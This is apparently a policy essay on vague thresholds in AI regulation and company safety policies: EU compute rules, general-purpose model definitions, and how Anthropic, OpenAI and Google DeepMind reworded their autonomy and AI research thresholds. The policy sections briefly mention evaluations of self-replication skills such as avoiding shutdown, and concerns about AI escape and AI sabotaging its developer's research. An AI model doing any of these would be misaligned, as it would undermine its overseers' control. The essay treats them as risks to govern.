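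The Commission uses a share instead of a fixed amount because training on the same quantity of text takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed amount would make companies that adapt large models into providers for fairly minor changes. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach a third at present, and it writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Most companies that adapt a model for their own customers can therefore ignore the rule, which seems to be the intention.

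The test works badly when the original maker keeps its compute figure secret. A company that modifies the model and neither knows the figure nor can estimate it has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the much lower threshold that the Commission uses to identify such models. The base model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so a company adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP would use about sixty times the substitute limit. Whether the modification made the company a provider would therefore depend on whether the original maker had published its compute figure.

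Several companies may also modify the same model in turn, and the Commission does not explain whether the "original model" is then the first one or the version the latest company received. If each company compares its work only with the version before it, the reference point moves at every step, as it did when officials compared each new wetland with the last one they had claimed. Measuring all the modifications together against the first model would prevent this, but every company in the chain would have to pass on its records.

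It can even be unclear who modified a model, because many customers order fine-tuning through the maker's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has since published answers linking responsibility to both the level of modification and operational control.

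California has no one-third rule. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a company adapting someone else's model seems to count only its own training. The vetoed SB 1047 defined modification to include "removing safeguards" and giving a model access to tools, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. Such changes can matter a great deal but use very little compute. The European test, based on a third of the original compute, would usually miss them, but it is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a modification that used little compute had made a significant change.

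The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new deadlines and narrower definitions for some products but no change to the compute rules. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. It may still change the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

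### Small models with large teachers

New York's RAISE Act originally treated some distilled models as frontier models regardless of their own training compute. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the act's definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train "a smaller model with similar capabilities". That wording suggests the rule was written because a low compute total is a poor measure of the danger from a small model that can do much of what a frontier model can. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the rule applied to developers who had spent at least $5 million on distillation, so it would have excluded most academic projects and hobbyists.

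The March 2026 amendments removed this rule before it could apply. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date.

Suppose that a model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model on it takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU total for the small model is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the text is private and 1.8 × 10^23 if it is public. Both figures are far below the 10^25 threshold because neither includes the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model. California's law does not mention synthetic data, but even counting the compute used to write the text would leave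 the small model far below the state's 10^26 threshold.

If the small model came from a company with no frontier model of its own, the California and New York laws would place no duties on that company, but the European Commission could still designate the model.

Leaving out the teacher's training is defensible. So much public text now comes from AI models that many developers cannot tell how much of their training data does, let alone how much computation went into the models that wrote it. The phrase "similar capabilities" would also have caused disputes like those over "substantially similar" drugs. But the exclusion means that the law can treat two models with the same abilities very differently because one of them learned from a teacher model.

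The Commission is not entirely consistent about companies that distil their own models. In one passage it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a maker's later work as part of the same model. Elsewhere it excludes the teacher's training compute from the total, even when the teacher and the student are the same model. A small model that a company distils from its own large one might therefore share the large model's legal status, or its compute count might restart from a low total.

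### Computation after release

A finished model can often do more if it has longer to work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in *More compute, more capability* by varying the number of tokens a model could use on each task. Models solved about 8 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks required up to 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model AISI tested broke into it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

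AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete with an 80 per cent chance of success. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. The models' training compute was the same in both tests, so no threshold based on training compute could reflect the difference. Larger budgets also raised scores on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent, but on a test of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

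Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none imposes obligations based on computation at the time of use. The state laws, which the review leaves out, do not count this computation either. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the EU's phrase about cumulative computation would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes them capable. That goes too far as a description of the current rules, which do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, though not the working it does for each customer.

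Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total would not help much. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a run of 30 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A popular service that processed a trillion tokens a day with the same model would use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days. A single long run that breaks into a network would therefore barely change the total, but ordinary use would push every popular model over the threshold, including those that only write emails. A rule aimed at long runs would need a separate measure, such as the budget for each task.

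The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. If a developer trains its next model on records of the work its current model did for customers, the computation that produced those records has produced training data. The Commission says to count computation used to generate private synthetic data, but does not say whether to count computation that the developer originally used to serve customers.

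### Counting more, and by family

One way to address these gaps is to include in a model's total the compute used for its teacher models, its earlier versions and every company's contribution. This would treat models with the same history alike. But developers would need to know their competitors' compute figures, and the same pretraining run could count toward the totals of hundreds of descendants. Many of these would be weak models, since a student model may learn only a little from a powerful teacher.

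Aggregating the compute of every ancestor model would also make the totals harder to work out and to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that governments rely on the figures companies report, and that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has an independent technical way to verify them. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials reviewing SB 53's definitions must consider, among other things, how complex it is to determine who is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

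Counting by model family is more practical, because one company holds all the records. The Commission already counts this way for a maker's own work. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the April 2025 draft would have let large modifications by the original maker create a new model, but the final version treats them as part of the old one. This is a good defence against stretching. If a model starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its maker adds 10^23 every month, it passes 10^25 in the twenty-first month, however little each update changed.

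Under family counting, a trivial update can subject a model to heavy duties, perhaps when much better models are already on sale. Its maker could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is no longer among the most advanced. Family counting also depends on deciding when a new family begins. The Commission starts the count at the "large pre-training run", but "large" has no sharp boundary either.

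## "General-purpose": a category defined by how many things a model can do

The EU's 10^25 threshold applies only to "general-purpose AI models", a wider category that legislators defined without a number. Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a model "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The category excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

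"Significant", "competently", "wide" and "distinct" are all matters of degree, and the AI Act defines none of them. A company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties are fairly light, but the stricter rules on systemic risk also apply only to general-purpose models, so neither set of duties covers a model outside the category.

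### A transcriber learns to answer questions

Suppose a company trains a model that only turns speech into text. Hardly anyone would call it general-purpose. Successive updates then let it translate its transcripts, summarise them, answer questions about a recording, and finally answer questions about anything. At each stage, the company can say that one more task does not make a specialised model general-purpose. Yet the final version is an ordinary AI assistant, which clearly belongs in the category.

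Counting the tasks doesn't help much, because tasks, unlike grains, don't come in units. Translating English into French and into German could be one task or two. If a model handles 50 language pairs, its company could count one task where a regulator counts 50. The word "competently" adds a second question of degree, since a model may summarise badly for several versions before it does so well.

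Question answering is the most plausible place to draw the line. Transcribing, translating and summarising are fixed operations on the user's input, whereas a user can phrase almost any task as a question, from checking a contract to planning a week's meals. A regulator could therefore ask whether the model can do tasks it was not specifically trained for. This is a better test than counting tasks, but it is still vague. The company could allow questions about the recording, then about the speaker's profession, then about related professions, creating another sorites series within this last step.

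Another approach is to measure the abilities behind the tasks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 framework by Burden and other researchers that covers four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Someone would still have to decide how to treat a model that is strong in three groups and weak in the fourth.

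### The Commission's substitute

The Commission decided that it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. Its guidelines instead offer an "indicative criterion" with two conditions. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

The 10^23 threshold comes from a recital in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By the usual formula, 10^23 operations are enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's April 2025 draft had proposed 10^22. Three months later, the Commission chose different reference models and raised the figure tenfold, because it had decided that the smallest of the original ones, which came from academic groups and non-profits, did not represent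 the models the Act should cover.

The Commission also weakened the test's legal effect. According to Orrick, the draft would have created a rebuttable presumption that a model meeting both conditions was general-purpose. The final criterion is only evidence, and the Commission calls it "not an absolute rule" in its FAQ. A model that meets both conditions can "exceptionally" fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and one that doesn't meet them can exceptionally qualify.

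When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines use invented examples to show which models the Commission would leave out.

| Example in the guidelines | Training compute | Meets the criterion, in the Commission's view? | General-purpose? |
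|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text from the internet | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Trained on text, but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Sharpens or repairs images | 10^24 | Yes | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Writes music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | Not if its tasks are narrow |
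| Makes sound effects, with some incoherent speech | 10^24 | Yes | Not if its tasks are narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

If the transcriber in the sorites series took 10^24 operations to train, it would meet the criterion before it learned to translate anything. Every later version would also meet it, so the criterion cannot show where in the series the model becomes general-purpose. The guidelines classify the models at the two ends of the series, but the classification of those in the middle depends on the phrase "narrow set of tasks", which is as vague as "wide range of distinct tasks".

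The Commission also applies its own criterion loosely. It says a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it "can generate images", although the criterion requires generating images from text. This does not change the outcome here, because the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway, but a company with a more versatile image editor could not be sure which version of the test applied.

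The compute condition is also subject to proxy drift. GPT-3, released in 2020, could already translate, summarise and answer questions, and took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a developer could have matched it with less than 10^23 operations by 2022. Such a model would fail the indicative test and could count as general-purpose only as an exception. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

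The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, left the definition unchanged. It altered the Act's list of definitions only to revise "safety component" and to add terms for company sizes. Enforcement has changed more. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

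### Model, system and provider

A model is roughly the trained network, and a system is the product a company builds around it. The AI Act sets different duties for each. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but does not define "AI model" alone.

Sun and colleagues found the same imbalance elsewhere. After screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most official definitions were based on work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, whose repeated revisions had added to the confusion. Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

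Under this proposal, refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of the model, while a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers is part of the system. A customer who removes the filter has therefore changed only the system, even though the product may have become much more dangerous.

Sun and colleagues describe disputes in which the distinction between a model and the system built on it mattered. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but those changes to the system may have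 left the data embedded in the model.

The "provider" is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A bank that commissions a model and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if the bank wrote none of the code. If an American developer supplies a model to a European company that builds a chatbot on it, the developer is the provider of the model, and the European company may be the provider of the chatbot, which is the system.

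A contract can also change which company counts as a model's provider. Suppose the American developer supplies its model only to a customer in Canada, who then sells a product containing it in Europe. The Commission would treat the developer as the provider unless it had clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the customer would be the provider. A sentence in a licence can therefore shift the duty to document a model from the company that trained it to one that may know little about how it was trained. The rule is reasonable when a developer really wants to stay out of Europe, but it also lets a developer whose customers sell there pass its duties on to them.

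The Digital Omnibus deals with a similar problem in enforcement. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A group therefore cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. Exceptions include systems in certain regulated products and some systems that banks or police forces provide.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the division leaves a gap in oversight. The Act recognises systemic risk in models, but people usually encounter that risk in systems, which may escape close scrutiny unless they fall into one of its listed high-risk categories. AISI found that the same models completed far longer cybersecurity tasks with larger token budgets. This supports Carey's concern, because whoever runs the system can set the budget.

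### Any autonomy at all

The Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it sets no minimum level, so the phrase does little to separate independent systems from simple tools. According to a recital, a system needs only "some degree of independence" from human involvement, and the Commission's separate guidelines on AI systems exclude only those that people must operate entirely by hand. A spam filter and a thermostat both have enough autonomy to meet this condition, but a thermostat is not an AI system under the Act because the definition also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

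Because any autonomy is enough, nobody has to decide how many minutes of unattended work make a system autonomous, and developers gain nothing by arguing that their system is only slightly autonomous. The phrase already covers almost everything, so it is hard to broaden, but it also cannot be used to identify the systems that most need control. AI companies try to identify those systems when they use "autonomy" as a trigger in their safety policies. The Act does treat autonomy as a matter of degree elsewhere. Carey lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

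California's SB 53 borrowed similar language but blurs the distinction between model and system by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of system that "varies in its level of autonomy". To count as a "foundation model", the model must also be trained on broad data, be designed for "generality of output", and be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Unlike the European definition, which is based on what a model can do, California's also depends on what the developer designed the model for.

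The difference seldom matters at present, because SB 53's duties begin at 10^26 operations and few companies would use that much computation on a narrow model. The European category begins at about a thousandth of that amount, where specialised models are common. A company that trained a very large model purely for biology could still argue in California that it had never aimed for general output.

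### Proteins as a language

ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, shows what a generality test can miss. Users supply part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with seven steps an attacker would need to complete to use a biological weapon. They judged that it could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation, but they call this judgement subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger.

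In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) distinguishes between chatbots, which may help more people attempt an attack, and biological models, which could make an attack far more destructive. The Act's drafters evidently had biology in mind, since the annex on systemic risk lists biological sequences among the types of input and output for the Commission to consider. But the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk only if it is already general-purpose. Its indicative criterion for general-purpose models requires language, images or video, and its guidelines exclude models of "physical systems" with a narrow set of tasks.

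Hopkins suggests two ways to include these models without amending the Act. The Commission could say that protein sequences are a language, or it could use its exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general.

Calling proteins a language would stretch the word a long way. The Commission chose language for its guidelines because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", which suggests human language. If strings of amino acids qualify, it is hard to see why chess notation does not. This reading would also leave out the most accessible version of ESM3, the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to that version, but one pass through its 771 billion tokens would take a model of that size only about 6.5 × 10^21, well below 10^23. The larger figure almost certainly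 belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, to which Hopkins attributes it. The Commission would therefore cover the version that users can reach only through an online service with safety filters, but not the one they can download.

The exception for general models has no compute condition, so it could cover both versions, but the Commission would have to accept that a model can be general within one field. ESM3 can predict structures, generate new sequences and label a protein's functions, and a biologist might well call these distinct tasks. By that standard, though, a chess program that can play openings, solve puzzles and analyse endgames might also count as general. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act does not say whether generality within one field is enough.

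A separate threshold for biological models would be cleaner. The threshold of 10^23 operations in Biden's executive order would have covered the largest ESM3 model without classifying it as general-purpose. It would have missed the small version, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities would be even better, if they could be tested. Either approach would probably require amending the Act, which takes much longer than issuing new guidelines.

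### Room to adapt, and room to relabel

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Legislators added the category in response to ChatGPT, which appeared unexpectedly the next year while they were still negotiating. Carey recounts that they considered "foundation models" and "frontier models" before settling on "general-purpose" as a catch-all. A closed list of tasks written in 2021 would probably have needed immediate rewriting. The loose wording also lets the Commission revise its compute figure, add benchmarks or recognise a new kind of model without going back to the European Parliament.

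Carey replies that this flexibility builds uncertainty into the law and leaves private companies to make important decisions about risk. He is mainly criticising the term "systemic risk", but the objection applies to generality too, because each developer first decides for itself whether its model is general-purpose. The guidelines make that decision easy for the maker of a large chatbot, but they help much less with a versatile image editor or a transcription model that now also summarises.

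Firms also have a reason to describe their products narrowly. A developer might sell a capable language model as a "legal drafting model" in the hope of staying outside the category, but this should not work, because the definition depends on what the model can do. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission said that a model tuned for one task or field may still be general-purpose.

How a provider describes a system matters more when officials classify it. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not rule out high-risk uses. The provider's instructions and advertising help to determine what the system is for. Two companies could therefore sell the same assistant, and only the one that did not exclude uses such as ranking job applicants would face the high-risk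 rules. The approach discourages vague marketing, but it also rewards providers for adding a disclaimer that customers may ignore.

The loose definition does little harm to the basic duties, since most large language models clearly belong in the category and a wrong guess usually means missing or unnecessary paperwork. Generality is harder to defend as an entry condition for the rules on systemic risk, because a model can be dangerous if it does one thing extremely well, even if it does little else.

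## How AI companies worded their autonomy thresholds and rewrote them

AI companies' own safety policies deal with narrow but dangerous models more directly than the EU's generality test does. They mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than what went into making it. A policy typically has separate thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and autonomy, and companies have struggled most with autonomy. At first they worried about models that could copy themselves between computers without help. Later they worried more about models that could take over AI research and speed up the development of even more capable ones.

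Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Changes to Anthropic's policy are fairly easy to follow because the company publishes every version with a change log. The policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current in December. The company's own board approves each revision.

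### From self-replication to research

The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as the number rises. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at 50 per cent of a set of tasks that tested the skills behind self-replication, such as acquiring money, finding its way around computer systems and avoiding shutdown. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours.

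Anthropic's policy set the threshold at 50 per cent but described its five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. A model that could do three of the five would score 60 per cent. If the company replaced two of those three with harder tasks that the model could not do, the score would drop to 20 per cent, and the model would fall below the threshold even though the 50 per cent figure had not changed. Anthropic did change its tasks in 2024. It later conceded that one reading of the policy also required an amendment, but maintained that the new tests were better.

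In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". The tasks still took an expert two to eight hours, but a model now had to be able to do "a wide range" of them instead of meeting the 50 per cent figure. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test more and prepare faster, but the model would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it had set the original threshold while still learning about the dangers, and now thought abilities at that level did not justify ASL-3.

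The automatic duty moved to an automated research threshold, which covered AI that does, or greatly speeds up, AI research and development. A model would cross it by fully automating the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made these criteria separate thresholds, called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had acceptably reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop foreign governments from stealing a model.

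AI R&D-5 had a number. Anthropic estimated how fast "effective compute", a measure that combines extra computation with better methods, had grown each year from 2018 to early 2024:

4.2 (more training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

A model would cross the line if it led to two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, rounded to 1,000 in the policy. But the last factor in the estimate, a threefold gain from improvements after training, was informal. If that gain had been twofold, the cut-off would have been about 550, so a modest error in the baseline would have roughly halved it.

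AI R&D-4, the threshold without a number, was the first to cause trouble. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A junior researcher's job includes running experiments, fixing code and noticing when a result looks wrong. A model may do most of this well and the rest badly, and no test score shows how much it can do badly and still count as crossing the threshold. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had promised when it launched its previous model to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

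### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 in version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, who compare the texts, the only remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, which was how Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5. The company no longer promised the written case that went with AI R&D-4 or the ASL-4 security that went with AI R&D-5, though both survived in some form as industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's own commitments were to publish regular Risk Reports and to pursue a public list of safety goals.

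Readers soon noticed that "two years of progress in one" could refer to either AI's abilities or researchers' output. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant abilities. That threshold is harder to reach, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, and the company finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, normal progress is ninefold a year, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency, so doubled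 progress would be 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

The baseline also changed. The February threshold used average progress from 2018 to 2024. The July threshold requires progress at double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If average growth was 35-fold a year but the fastest sustained growth was 50-fold, the cut-off would rise from about 1,200-fold to 2,500-fold.

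July's changes also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but the observed rate of progress would be unchanged. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because progress may simply continue at the same rate. It says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

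| Version | Measure | Cut-off | Consequence | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tasks that test self-replication skills | 50 per cent success | ASL-3 safeguards | – |
| October 2024, checkpoint | Software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | "A wide range" of them | More tests and faster preparation | Softer |
| October 2024, research threshold | A junior researcher's job, or the pace of AI progress | Full automation, or about 1,000-fold growth in a year | Stronger security and a written safety case | Higher than the 2023 line |
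| March 2025 | The same two, as separate thresholds | Unchanged | ASL-3 security and a safety case for the job, at least ASL-4 security for the pace | Neither higher nor lower |
| February 2026 | The pace of AI progress | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Risk Reports and work on published goals | Higher and softer |
| July 2026 | The work of all research staff, or the pace of AI progress | Full substitution, or double the fastest earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause | Much the same, in more detail | Higher for the pace |

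None of these changes clearly lowered the threshold. Another change reversed the default for uncertain cases. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The July 2026 threshold is met only "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so a borderline model now counts as below the threshold by default.

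The steps required at this threshold had also become things Anthropic was doing anyway. In the July text, they include ambitious security research and a way of finding weaknesses in safeguards that works better than the company's public bounty programme. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, completed the second goal in October, almost three months early. Crossing the threshold would therefore require less new work than under the old policy, though Anthropic is more likely to do that work.

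### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first policies, like Anthropic's, treated self-replication as a reason for strict safeguards. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies stopped using it as an automatic trigger for those safeguards and concentrated on automated research.

| Policy | Thresholds for autonomy or research | Consequence | Effect of the change |
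|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | High: novel engineering work that is a significant step towards self-improvement. Critical: fully autonomous AI research, self-replication or escape | No release at High and no further development at Critical, if safeguards do not reduce the risk | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | Strong security at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Critical line higher, High consequence softer |
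| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Significantly faster research at a leading laboratory, or automation of the whole research process at a fraction of the labour cost | Safeguards on security and release | – |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Overall AI progress well above historical rates, or automation of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost | Safeguards on security and release | First line higher, second lower |

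OpenAI's 2025 threshold for the pace of research is five times the normal rate of progress, much higher than Anthropic's threshold of double. At the ninefold yearly progress in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace gives 9^2, or 81-fold, growth in a year, and five times the pace gives 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI requires that speed for only several months, but a company could still pass Anthropic's threshold long before reaching OpenAI's. OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research agent, has no numerical threshold.

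Google DeepMind's second line made the threshold easier to cross, because a model can automate one team's work well before it can run the whole research process. Companies rarely change a threshold in this direction. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the two might be years of progress apart. In September 2025 the company also strengthened the consequence of crossing the line by extending its safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside Google.

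In 2026 OpenAI changed its procedures more than its definitions. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a requirement for written safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. These reviews make the exact position of a capability threshold less important, because reviewers can object to a model on either side of it.

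### Exceptions that depend on rivals

A company can keep a threshold as written but make its duty depend on what other companies do. Williams and Freund trace how an exception of this kind grew at Anthropic. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

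That exception was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many readers took this as an unconditional promise to pause if necessary.

Before version 3, Anthropic's future safeguards started at a high level and could drop if rivals were careless. Version 3 starts them at a lower level and raises them in two situations. If the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a model above the automated research threshold, it must delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their safeguards.

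If three companies were at about the same level, two of them careful and one secretive, Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and could not show that all its rivals were careful, so neither commitment would apply. Competitive pressure is also likely to be greatest in that situation. Even a company with a lead has to delay only while it believes the lead is significant, so a long delay could end the obligation. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

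OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must say so publicly, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Without the last condition, two companies could take turns lowering their standards, each citing the other's weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy includes a looser warning that its safeguards would be much less useful if other developers did not adopt them.

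The case for these exceptions is fairly strong. If one careful company stops while several careless ones continue, the result may be equally dangerous models and less safety research. But the exceptions make a threshold much harder for outsiders to enforce. A model's abilities are already hard to establish, and outsiders would also need to know what rival companies were building in secret and how well they were guarding it.

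### Eight days in May

Companies can also change what a safeguard means shortly before they have to provide it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working with a foreign government's help. The new version excluded theft by any state-compromised insider and any "sophisticated" insider.

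A footnote in the 2025 policy defines the "sophisticated" risk as coming from anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore has little to do with skill, and an ordinary engineer who could ask for such access would count. The standard still covered other employees, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help amateurs build weapons, although it had not established this, and its policy required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept the capability threshold and applied it cautiously, but eased the standard that crossing it would trigger.

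Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, its main worry was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without any theft. These are sensible arguments about where to spend effort, but none depended on events in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made them when it wrote the standard. Because the change came a week before the deadline, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had found a mistake or missed its target.

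### The incentive not to declare

The more a threshold costs the company that crosses it, the more reason the company has to find that it has not. In simplified form, a company that cared only about money would stay silent if:

cost of the consequence > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

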